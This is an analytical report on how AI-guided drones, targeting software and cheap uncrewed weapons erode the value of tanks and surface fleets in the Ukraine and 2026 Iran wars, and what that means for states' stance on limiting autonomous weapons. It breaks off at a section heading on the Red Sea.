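# Which military advantages AI erodes, and how that affects states' willingness to limit military AI

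## What does it mean for AI to erode a military advantage?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now guides some drones to their targets, identifies vehicles in video and helps military staffs decide what to strike. Many of the weapons that carry such software cost far less than a tank, a warship or an air base, so AI may reduce the value of forces that states took decades to build. Governments are negotiating limits on such weapons, largely under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

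The United States and Russia hold the largest stocks of heavy forces left over from the Cold War, and they also lead the resistance to a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Such an instrument would create legal duties, unlike voluntary guidelines or a political declaration. Their resistance is not what the threatened-incumbent hypothesis predicts, which is that states will want to limit a new weapon that makes their existing forces less valuable. A rival explanation, the capability hypothesis, is that states able to build the new weapon well resist limits, whatever happens to their older forces. The new weapons may also have hurt the old forces less than the headlines suggest, in which case the resistance is less puzzling.

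An incumbent is a state whose military strength rests on large, costly forces built up over decades. A legacy asset is a crewed platform, base or large formation that an incumbent already owns, such as a destroyer, an air base or a tank force. Even a destroyer launched last year is a legacy asset, because it belongs to a way of fighting that the state has already invested in.

### What a new technology does to an old force

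A new technology can destroy the value of a legacy asset, raise the cost of using it, or make it more useful.

A military asset can lose its value without being destroyed. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Ten years at that pace would bring a century's worth of ordinary progress. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. A submarine that carries nuclear missiles deters only while it is hard to find, so it could lose its value without being sunk. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. It illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence about drones, because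 the paper concerns general-purpose AI and leaves out the narrow software that guides a weapon onto its target.

The same paper gives a historical example of countries losing an advantage other than a weapon. Inventors developed the marine chronometer for commercial navigation. It let ships fix their longitude precisely, and countries that had been safe from European navies soon became vulnerable to them.

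A less dramatic effect is that an advantage becomes more expensive to use. An air base under regular drone attack can still launch aircraft, but it may need interceptors, shelters and spare runways to launch as many as before. Outside observers can easily mistake this for a total loss of value. For a month or two, a navy that pulls its ships back from a coast because the escorts are busy elsewhere looks like a navy that can no longer go there.

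Technology can also help the incumbent. In the mid-nineteenth century, the electric telegraph gave governments close to real-time command of forces they already had. How much an incumbent gains depends on whether it can absorb the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology itself. They compare the present with the early years of electricity, when factory owners simply used it to replace a central source of mechanical power.

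AI can have all of these effects on one asset at once. It might make a destroyer easier to hit, more expensive to protect and better at spotting incoming missiles. The destroyer's owner will view arms control according to the net effect.

### From remote control to an autonomous weapon

The pilot of a remotely controlled drone watches video from the aircraft and steers it by radio until it hits its target. The radio link is the weak point, especially near the end of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the defender's jammers. Defenders exploit this weakness with electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio links, navigation and sensors.

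AI terminal guidance removes part of it. The pilot still finds, chooses and marks the target, but onboard software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, even if the radio link is lost. The software has to track one object in the camera's view, but it doesn't have to identify the object.

Machine target recognition is harder because the software has to tell a tank from a tractor. In its modest form, the software highlights likely targets on the pilot's screen and the pilot picks one. It also introduces errors that matter less when a person identifies the target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as brittleness, meaning that a model's performance can drop sharply in conditions unlike its training data, as when a model trained on forest scenes misidentifies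 vehicles in a desert.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Turning a less autonomous weapon into one can take little extra work. If a drone can already recognise a tank and steer itself into a marked object, someone only has to connect the two functions.

This makes the steps harder to separate in practice than in theory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area before diving onto a target, may switch between a mode in which a person authorises the attack and one in which AI carries it out. Its autonomy can therefore vary by mission, and an observer cannot tell which mode it used from the model name or the wreckage. The same caution applies to published lists of AI weapons. The table of military systems in Simmons-Edler and colleagues' paper includes Russia's Lancet and Geran-2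 munitions, but it covers systems with documented "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", so inclusion is weak evidence that AI carried out any given strike. They write only that the Lancet "reportedly" has AI-based autonomous targeting.

Governments and researchers also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, US submissions to the UN include any system that can find, choose and attack targets with deadly force once its operator has stopped intervening. Critics object that this could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. It would certainly include the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar emissions with simple, predictable tracking. At the other extreme, one influential definition requires a system to expand its own capabilities beyond human expectations, without human intervention. Simmons-Edler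 and colleagues note that thresholds like this exclude most weapons that are deployed or close to it. A state could therefore support a ban drafted in those terms and give up almost nothing.

AI-enabled targeting, unlike these weapons, is software that sifts sensor data to find, rank and propose targets, which people then approve or reject. The US system Project Maven and the Israeli system Lavender are deployed examples. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would regulate such software alongside the weapons, because its advice can shape lethal decisions that it does not execute. Grouping them is reasonable when assessing risks, but not necessarily when assessing military effects. A targeting system supplies human staffs with targets for the aircraft, guns and missiles they already own, so on its face it makes those legacy assets more useful.

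### Would the same loss have happened without AI?

Drones, missiles and AI have spread through the same wars at the same time, so losses caused by drones or missiles can be wrongly attributed to AI. One way to test whether AI made the difference is to ask whether the same loss would have occurred with remotely piloted drones or ordinary missiles.

One test of whether AI caused a military result is whether the result would have happened without it. If a pilot flies a drone into a tank over a working radio link, the drone would have hit without AI, even if it had guidance software on board. If jamming cuts the link a few hundred metres out and the drone still hits, AI terminal guidance probably caused the hit, though a second piloted drone or an artillery shell might have destroyed the same tank an hour later. Old weapons can also be autonomous without using AI. A naval mine attacks without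 further human action, so it might count as an autonomous weapon under the broad US wording, but an old mine contains no AI, so AI can't have caused the result.

Two complications come up repeatedly. The first is that AI might change a campaign without making a difference to any single hit, for instance by letting one operator manage several drones or letting a poorly trained pilot do the work of a good one. An assessment therefore has to cover total losses as well as individual ones. The second is that AI-enabled targeting software is used before anyone fires. An ordinary missile may do all the damage, but the staff might not have found the target in time without the software. The assessment then depends on whether people with older tools would have found it, and usually only the attacker can know that.

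### The cost-exchange ratio

Much of the argument that legacy assets are finished rests on price. The cost-exchange ratio is what the attacker spends to destroy or exhaust something, divided by what the defender loses or spends. If ten drones at 1,000 dollars each destroy a tank worth 2 million dollars (round numbers, for illustration only), then:

(10 × 1,000) / 2,000,000 = 0.005

The attacker has spent half a cent for each dollar of damage, a ratio of 0.005. Any ratio below 1 means the attack cost less than the damage it did. The attacker's spending has to include the drones that missed. If it took two hundred drones to get one hit, the ratio would be 0.1.

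The ratio omits the target's value to the mission. A tank parked in a depot and a tank leading an assault through a minefield cost the same to replace, but losing the second may end the assault. The ratio also omits the cost of a failed defence. Firing a 3 million dollar interceptor at a 30,000 dollar drone gives a poor ratio of 0.01. But if the drone had an even chance of hitting a 100 million dollar aircraft, the expected loss from holding fire was 50 million dollars, far more than the price of the interceptor. The defender's main problem is running out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones, and a single ratio can't show when that will happen.

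### The two wars that supply the evidence

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after massing between 169,000 and 190,000 troops near the border. By April it had retreated from around Kyiv, and later that year Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive made limited gains. In August 2024 Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region, where North Korean soldiers later fought on the Russian side. DW's *Four years of war in Ukraine* (2026) reported that by its fourth anniversary the conflict had become a slow war of attrition. Russia held about 20% of the country, and the number of soldiers killed, injured or missing on both sides could soon reach 2 million, according to the same report. US-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 produced no breakthrough. As of 4 December, the parties had set no date for another round,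 and Russian drone and missile strikes on Ukraine were continuing (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026).

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026 with joint US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran responded by attacking Israel, US bases across the region and sites in neighbouring states, while the Iran-backed militia Hezbollah attacked Israel from Lebanon, according to the UK House of Commons Library's briefing *Iran in 2026*. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April, but further talks failed and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran on 13 April. On 17 June the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum declaring an end to military operations, but Israel's prime minister said it did not bind his country (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Within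 about two weeks of the deal's announcement, the United States had blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. By mid-July it had resumed its blockade (Brennan and El-Bawab, 2026, *US completes latest round of strikes*). At the end of November, talks had stalled and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in the first weeks (ABC News, 2026, *Iran live updates*).

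The Gulf war shows why the definitions matter. On 3 December Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that another oil tanker had struck a mine in the strait despite US air cover, while US Central Command said its blockade had redirected 163 commercial vessels, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Both claims come from parties to the war. If the Iranian claim is true, the mine strike is an example of sea denial, which means preventing an enemy from using a stretch of sea, rather than sea control, which means being able to use it oneself. It is not evidence about AI. Cost-exchange ratios also don't count deaths, such as the six people killed by a drone attack in Kuwait, the war's deadliest strike on US soldiers. The stronger side uses cheap drones too. US Central Command said the opening US strikes included the first combat use of low-cost one-way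 attack drones based on an Iranian design.

### What arms control can limit

Arms control can restrict the possession, number, use or spread of weapons. The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines bans its members from having them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let its parties keep battleships but capped the tonnage. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to stockpile them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the states that already have them.

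Some of these limits are hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count battleships, but if the same munition can operate with or without human authorisation, they would have to inspect its software to enforce a cap on autonomous weapons. A rule on use, such as requiring a person to approve each attack, avoids the need to count weapons, but compliance is hard to verify afterwards. Controls on spread are difficult because civilian and military AI differ little, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe, although governments already restrict exports of AI hardware.

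A treaty that required human approval of every attack would protect an incumbent's tanks and ships only from the losses that full autonomy adds. It would not restrict remotely piloted drones, ordinary missiles or mines, and it would probably permit AI terminal guidance, because a person has chosen the target. If full autonomy adds few losses, an incumbent could be losing a great deal to new weapons and still have little to gain from signing.

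## Are large ground forces losing their value?

An army usually attacks by gathering enough tanks, infantry and guns at one point to outnumber the defenders there, then trying to break through. Neither side can reliably do this any more on the Ukrainian front, which hurts established military powers that have spent decades buying armour. The main cause is cheap drones that people fly by remote control. AI guidance came into wide use only after those drones had broken up the large formations, although it now seems to be extending the danger to roads far behind the front.

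### How drones stop an army from massing

A massed attack works best when the defender learns of it too late to respond. Small reconnaissance drones, some with thermal cameras, now hover over the front in Ukraine day and night, and larger winged ones watch more than 100 kilometres beyond it. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that practically every Ukrainian combat unit has live video from such drones. Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers and Australian officials and specialists, about the period from June 2024 to June 2026. Such interviews are good evidence of how units fight, but not of overall numbers.

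The video goes to command posts that also direct artillery and strike drones, so an attack can quickly follow detection. Molloy reports a gap of three minutes in some cases, and just over 30 seconds in some where AI helped analyse the data. A battalion takes far longer to assemble. In one engagement, a Ukrainian unit used commercial drones to find a massed column of Russian armour, and crews using existing types of artillery halted it within minutes because they knew where to aim.

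Drones also carry out many of the strikes themselves. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small remotely controlled aircraft whose pilot wears video goggles. Together, drones and guns make the ground lethal for some distance behind each front line. Molloy describes a zone 5 to 15 kilometres deep in one passage and strikes reaching 30 to 40 kilometres in another. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), Ukraine plans to deepen the zone from 20 to 100 kilometres by hitting the Russian rear.

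The zone's depth matters because an attacking force has to cross all of it before reaching the defender's trenches. At an illustrative speed of 20 kilometres an hour, a column takes 45 minutes to cross 15 kilometres and two hours to cross 40. If a strike can come within three minutes of detection, the defender can make many attempts.

Armies have responded by attacking in smaller groups. Russian assaults once involved 30 to 50 people, according to the November 2026 RBC-Ukraine article *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* ("Ukraine made 8 to 9 million FPV drones this year"). Molloy finds that they now involve detachments of 3 to 10, often moving at night, on foot or on motorcycles. Tanks are poorly suited to this kind of fighting because they are easy to spot and need fuel brought forward through the same zone.

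Drones can wear out an infantry unit without hitting many of its soldiers. Soldiers under cover at the very front are fairly hard for drones to hit, and one of Molloy's interviewees saw the worst disruption 5 to 15 kilometres further back, where troops travel to and from their positions. Ukrainian soldiers used to spend about a week at the front before being relieved. In some positions they now stay for 90 to 120 days, partly because Ukraine is short of replacements, and the wounded may wait days for evacuation.

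In November 2025, dense fog blinded Ukrainian reconnaissance around the city of Pokrovsk for several days, and Russian forces attacked with a column of vehicles that drones would normally have destroyed. Armour became usable again as soon as the defenders couldn't see it. This suggests that tanks have lost value more because they are vulnerable on the way to the fight than because they are less useful once there. It also suggests that an army that could blind the enemy's drones for a few days by other means would regain much of that value.

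### Supply by robot

By 2024 Russian drones and artillery had closed large stretches of the front to Ukrainian supply convoys. Ukrainian brigades began to fly supplies in at night with heavy multirotor drones, which carry about 15 kilograms, enough for some ammunition, food and water. Artillery shells and fuel still have to go by truck or crewed aircraft.

Ground robots have since taken over much of the work. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) cites Ukrainian Defence Ministry data showing that missions rose just over fourfold, from 7,511 in January 2026 to 31,398 in October. The vast majority were simple supply runs. Units earn points for each successful mission and spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to overcount, but overcounting alone probably doesn't explain a rise this steep. In February 2026, *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk,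 Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, still described ground robots as experimental and reported communications trouble on the last stretch to the front. That description now looks dated, at least for supply.

Most of these machines are remotely controlled. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but Molloy notes that human operators controlled the machines throughout. Ukraine's army is using ground robots to adapt to the loss of its trucks. They keep small groups of soldiers alive in trenches, but seem unlikely to be able to keep a tank battalion supplied with fuel.

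### How much of the killing drones do

Molloy credits drones with about 80% of battlefield casualties, 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, and 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. Molloy's footnote for these numbers cites a February 2026 Reuters story about Russian drone attacks that killed four people. The numbers do not come from the 38 interviews. Later in the study, Molloy writes that artillery "continues to account for the majority of battlefield casualties", which can't be true if drones cause 80% of them.

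Part of the discrepancy may come from how losses are credited, since a drone often finds the target that a shell then hits. The artillery passage may also describe an earlier phase of the war. Either way, the 80% figure is too weakly sourced to rely on heavily, although the broader picture of drones as a leading cause of losses fits what the interviewees describe.

Even an accurate share of casualties caused by drones would overstate how much drones have changed. Ukraine came to depend on FPV drones partly because it ran short of artillery ammunition. With more shells, its guns would have killed some of the soldiers that drones killed.

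Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's military, counted 13,468 Russian soldiers struck in September, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November, or 50,266 in all. The count includes both wounded and killed, and leaves out strikes by the rest of Ukraine's forces. The branch verifies strikes in Delta, the Ukrainian military's digital map of the battlefield, so the checking is systematic but not independent. The monthly figure rose by nearly half over the autumn. More drones, better guidance or more Russian soldiers attacking in the open could explain the rise.

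Ukraine's General Staff claims about 1,656,000 Russian combat losses between February 2022 and the end of November 2026. That is compatible with DW's figure from nine months earlier of nearly 2 million for both sides together. Neither figure separates out the losses caused by drones.

### How many drones Ukraine makes

Strikes on this scale take an enormous number of drones. The table shows drone output by year, with growth calculated from the raw figures. The numbers originate with Ukrainian officials or media, except for Molloy's 2022 figure, which is a rough estimate for seven companies.

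| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Multiple of the year before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,000 | – | Molloy |
| 2023 | 800,000 | 160 | Euromaidan Press |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 2.75 | Euromaidan Press |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | about 1.8 | Euromaidan Press |
| 2026 | 8 to 9 million (FPV drones only) | about 2 | RBC-Ukraine |

The growth from 5,000 drones in 2022 to 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025 is a 900-fold rise, or an increase of 89,900%, not the 900% that Molloy gives. Molloy's figure probably comes from a different comparison. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone production soars, creating sky army ten times bigger* (2025) reported that monthly output rose from 20,000 to 200,000 within a year, which is an increase of 900%. That count presumably covered fewer kinds of drone, because 20,000 a month would make only 240,000 a year, far below the 2.2 million in the table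 for 2024.

The 2026 figures vary too. In July President Zelensky put output at 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In October the Defence Ministry said that deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, a rise of about 270%. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, mistakenly gives the rise as 370%.

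*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts Ukraine's 2024 drone output at nearly 2 million, slightly below Ukraine's own figure. Production seems to have roughly doubled each year since 2023. Even so, units at the front need more. The Centre for Eastern Studies, a Polish research institute, estimated in October 2025 that one brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed around 2,500.

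### What AI terminal guidance adds

AI can't have created the danger zone near the front, because the roads there were already closed to trucks in 2024, when few drones used AI. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, which made up about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built.

It can make the zone deadlier, however. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation, its term for software that includes AI terminal guidance, raises the share of drones that hit their target from between 10 and 20% to between 70 and 80%. If every attempt has the same chance p of hitting, the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1/p. Taking the middle of each range:

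1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 drones without the software

1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3 drones with it

The software cuts the number of drones per hit by a factor of five. That is close to what CSIS heard about practice at the front, where units could often use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. The difference is larger for a commander who wants to be fairly certain. A 90% chance of at least one hit takes 15 drones at the lower rate and 2 at the higher one. (This assumes that each attempt is independent. In practice a jammer that defeats one piloted drone will often defeat the next, so the lower rate may flatter the older drones.)

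Lock-on software matters less financially than one might expect, because drones were already far cheaper than the tanks they destroy. Molloy gives about 150 dollars as the price of a simple lock-on system. If a drone costs 500 dollars, a figure chosen for illustration, one hit costs about 3,300 dollars without the software and 870 with it. On the generous assumption that one hit destroys a 2 million dollar tank, the cost-exchange ratio (the attacker's cost divided by the tank's) falls from about 0.0017 to 0.0004. Even if destroying the tank took ten hits, the ratio without the software would be only 0.017.

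AI reduces the number of drones and skilled pilots a brigade needs. At the higher hit rate of 75%, a brigade with 500 drones a month would score 375 hits. At the lower rate of 15%, it would need 2,500 drones a month for the same result, which is also the number the Centre for Eastern Studies thought a brigade required. Training is shorter too. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

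These hit rates are less certain than the arithmetic suggests. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, not on a controlled trial. Molloy quotes a higher baseline from Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Brave1, Ukraine's state platform for defence technology. Makarchuk estimates that 30 to 50% of ordinary FPV drones hit, or as few as 10% with novice pilots, compared with around 80% with AI. For an average pilot, AI would therefore multiply the hit rate by 1.6 to 2.7, well short of five. In The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules, claims a rise from 20 to 80% in one brigade, based on preliminary results. The estimates agree fairly well on the hit rate with AI but differ on the rate without it, as one would expect if the gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill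 and how much jamming the drone meets.

Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass cable back to its pilot, and jammers can't interrupt the signal. Russian forces were flying these drones by March 2024. The cable is heavy and catches on trees, but in January 2026 the drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50. Within that distance, fibre-optic drones could have made many of the hits that AI drones make now.

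### From the trenches to the supply roads

In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, concluded that as of June 2025 neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Both armies had run into trouble with machine vision and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. The institute described footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such software for almost two years said that it was "raw" and had problems following moving targets, and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS, by contrast, reported recognition at an average of one kilometre in combat.

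Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting on FPV drones to 2025. Winged "middle-strike" drones, which fly much further, followed in 2026. Axe reports that from that spring they relentlessly struck Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 kilometres) from the front. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these drones a year. Axe gives no count of destroyed trucks when describing this change, so the scale of the damage is uncertain.

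The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the institute was writing before most of the spread that Axe describes. It also expected more of an AI drone than AI terminal guidance, including the ability to identify and select targets for itself. The Kyiv Independent compares terminal guidance to the focus tracking on an ordinary camera and describes it as fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones.

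Complaints about the software also concern different tasks. The manufacturer had trouble getting it to follow moving targets, while an officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces described trouble finding targets. He told Euromaidan Press that in tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed Russian tanks that human pilots could see. His account appears in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews from the first part of 2026. If Axe is right about the convoys, the software has become much better at following vehicles. The officer's criticism could still hold, because a person can find the vehicles for the software to follow.

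AI probably makes a bigger difference on these distant roads than in the trenches. A pilot close to the front can switch to a fibre-optic drone. At 200 kilometres, the target is too far away for a cable and radio contact is hard to keep. A satellite terminal may cost too much to mount on a drone that will explode. A missile aimed at fixed coordinates can hit a depot but not a moving truck. So if the link drops in the final approach, onboard guidance may be the only affordable way to finish the attack. Without it, some of these convoys would presumably have got through.

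For a large army, this is the most worrying use of AI so far. Tank and artillery units need more fuel and ammunition than other units, and they could once stockpile both safely beyond the range of enemy guns.

Full autonomy remains rare, if it exists on the front at all. The Institute for the Study of War passed on a report that Russia was testing 30 to 50 drones a day, in groups of two to six, that chose their own targets and struck without an operator's approval. These were autonomous weapons if the report was accurate, but developers and soldiers told Euromaidan Press the following year that no weapon could yet reliably do the whole job on its own. Ukrainian units have used software that lets small groups of drones determine which one strikes first, but the operator sets the search area and gives the order to attack.

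### Does mass still matter?

Big armies are not obsolete, although Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has argued that cheap drones leave armoured vehicles defenceless.

Soldiers are still needed to occupy ground. Molloy's interviewees, including those most enthusiastic about drones, insist on this because a drone can deny a trench to the enemy but can't occupy it for a month. Ukraine reported a partial exception in late 2025, when it said a ground robot with a machine gun had held a frontline position for almost six weeks, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. But that was a single defensive position, and neither army has shown that it can take and keep a town this way.

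The Ukrainian casualty claims imply that troop numbers still matter. If drones from a single branch struck 20,000 Russian soldiers in November, most armies would have had to stop attacking. Russia could continue only because it kept recruiting more people. It now sends them forward in a steady stream of small groups instead of large formations, and a state with a small population could not keep that up for long. Even Russia has limits. According to Euromaidan Press, its ratio of losses to recruits was starting to look grim by early 2026.

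Ukraine faces the same pressure, with a manpower disadvantage that the Kyiv Independent puts at about three to one. CSIS found wide agreement among Ukrainian commanders and officials that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat, and described this as an existential necessity. The effort to replace infantry suggests that the army still needs the work they do. Drones also need people. One of Molloy's interviewees said a single mission takes a pilot, a technician, a driver, a munitions specialist, a commander and a covering team, plus separate crews for reconnaissance and for relaying the signal.

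The larger side in a war can use cheap drones too. Russia makes about 30,000 long-range one-way attack drones a year and plans to double that, according to a New York Times estimate quoted by Petriv in *Russia Produces 30,000 Attack Drones Annually, Plans to Double Output*. A Ukrainian military intelligence estimate, reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia can produce up to 2,700 Shahed-type drones per month*, works out at up to 32,400 a year. These drones are much larger than FPV drones, so neither figure should be compared with Ukraine's millions of FPV drones. Russia also began mass-producing fibre-optic drones sooner, and Ukraine was still trying to catch up in mid-2025.

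An established military power's tanks have lost more value than its population and industry. A state that owns thousands of armoured vehicles but can't replace soldiers or build drones quickly is seriously vulnerable. Russia has lost much of the use of its armour but can still fight a war of attrition because it has recruits and factories.

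## Can surface fleets still control the sea?

Russia has also lost the use of much of its Black Sea Fleet to Ukraine, which has almost no navy and scuttled its own flagship early in the invasion so that Russia couldn't capture it. Missiles, mines and remotely steered boats did most of the damage to the Russian fleet, and AI may only have begun to matter at sea in 2026. Ukraine still hasn't gained command of the Black Sea. Similarly, Iran has stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz but can't protect its own ships there.

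### Why denial is cheaper than control

Controlling a stretch of sea costs more than denying it to an enemy, because control has to hold every day. Suppose an escort defeats 95% of the attacks on the tankers around it. The chance that at least one of 20 attacks gets through is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The attacker may not need many hits, because shipowners and insurers decide whether a tanker sails, and a few fires can put them off.

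The equipment is cheaper too. Hochberg (2026), a physicist who thinks cheap boats are undoing the large navies, prices a modern drone boat at about $200,000, an anti-ship missile at about $2 million and a US destroyer at about $2.5 billion. A missile needs thrust and lift to carry its warhead, whereas a boat floats, and an explosion at the waterline also damages the target by flooding it. An attacker that lost 100 boats sinking one destroyer would lose about $20 million in equipment, a cost-exchange ratio of 0.008.

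However, the attacker gets less for the money. A state that depends on sea trade needs to know its shipping will be safe, and *Why navies still matter in the age of drones* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) *The Strategist*, points out that drones can disrupt shipping but can't guarantee its safety.

### From the Moskva to the retreat from Crimea

In February 2022 the Russian fleet was blockading Ukraine's ports and threatening to land troops near Odesa. It also helped bombard Ukraine. Russia launched 225 Kalibr cruise missiles from the sea in two months, according to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group that worked directly with the naval and special operations units whose campaign it describes.

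The cruiser *Moskva* protected Russia's other ships with the only long-range air defence missiles afloat in the Black Sea. *Long Neptune Strike* (Gossrow, 2026) recounts how Ukraine sank it in April 2022 with two Neptune anti-ship missiles. No drone hit the ship. A Neptune flies to the area where its launch crew expects the target, switches on a radar and steers itself towards what it finds. Such seekers are decades old and don't need AI. Argentina hit British ships with radar-guided Exocets in 1982.

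Ukraine then turned to uncrewed surface vessels, or drone boats, which an operator or onboard software steers. On 29 October 2022 it sent several drone boats and aerial drones against Sevastopol, the fleet's main base in Crimea. Operators steered the boats by video over a satellite link. Hochberg describes the 2022 boats as single-use craft with a range below 200 miles and very limited autonomy.

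The next serious damage came from other weapons. In September 2023 Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which Britain and France had supplied, wrecked the landing ship *Minsk* and holed the submarine *Rostov-on-Don* in a Sevastopol repair yard. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state platform, reported that the patrol ship *Pavel Derzhavin* struck a mine the following month and that a drone boat hit it two days later as it tried to move. Neither the missiles, which flew to fixed points, nor the mine had to follow a moving ship.

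Ukrainian drone boats sank the Russian missile corvette *Ivanovets* in January 2024 and the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* in February. By then Ukraine was sending the boats in groups, so the defenders had to stop every one. Human operators still steered the boats. The ships' crews defended themselves mainly with booms, nets and small arms, which the Snake Island Institute judges inadequate.

By early 2024 Russia had moved the most important ships of its Black Sea Fleet east from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, on the Russian mainland. RUSI, a British defence institute, estimates that Ukraine had destroyed or disabled over 20% of the fleet. Its *Lessons for the Royal Navy’s Future Operations* gives drone boats most of the attention, but attributes the retreat to a combination of drone boats and expensive anti-ship and land-attack missiles. RUSI understands that Ukraine received about 300 Storm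 Shadow land-attack missiles and their French equivalents, though the number it fired at ports is not public. Days of drone attacks preceded each reported missile strike.

### Later attacks in the air, under water and in port

Aircraft had been one of Russia's better defences against drone boats. The boats sit so low that a ship's radar may not detect them until late, but a helicopter can spot and shoot them from above. In May 2025 Ukraine said that drone boats carrying modified air-to-air missiles had shot down two Su-30 fighters. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treats the claim as unconfirmed. If it's true, every patrol now risks being shot at by the boats, which matters more than the loss of two jets. People operated the boats remotely, and the missiles homed in on their targets after launch, as air-to-air missiles have since the 1950s.

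In December 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that an underwater drone had hit a submarine at Novorossiysk. Russia denied any damage. This attack is the most likely of the series to have run without a pilot, because radio barely penetrates seawater. An underwater drone has to follow a preset course, trail a cable or raise an antenna, and the SBU did not say which this one did. Even a preset course wouldn't imply AI, because a moored submarine doesn't move and torpedoes could hold a course long before they carried computers.

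Ukraine kept attacking Novorossiysk in 2026. An August raid combined Neptune missiles, jet-powered drones and drone boats, and reportedly damaged four warships, including two frigates (Rzeczpospolita, *Zmasowany atak na główny przyczółek rosyjskiej floty. Analiza strat Rosji*, 2026, "Massed attack on the Russian fleet's main foothold"). On 9 September a longer-range version of the Neptune hit the same two frigates and a corvette. Gossrow judges from satellite images that the missiles did significantly more damage than the earlier drones, probably because the missiles are heavier.

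Gossrow also counts the Russian ships and submarines in the Black and Caspian Seas that could carry Kalibr missiles. Of a possible 17, six are damaged and out of service, and eight are still active. The other three cannot enter the Black Sea because the Bosporus is closed to them. The strait's closure, rather than drones, therefore explains a third of the nine missing vessels.

The campaign has also spread. The Kyiv Independent's *'Revenge is inevitable'* reported that in July the Ukrainian Navy said a drone boat had sunk the patrol ship *Izumrud* off Novorossiysk, 300 kilometres from the front. In November drone boats sank the corvette *Merkury* in Benghazi, Libya. *Ukraine’s Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) cites an Associated Press account that defenders destroyed at least four boats and two got through. The boats now reach far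 beyond the Black Sea, but the *Merkury*, like the frigates, was in port, where a warship is about as easy a target as it can be.

### The Red Sea: safe warships, empty lanes

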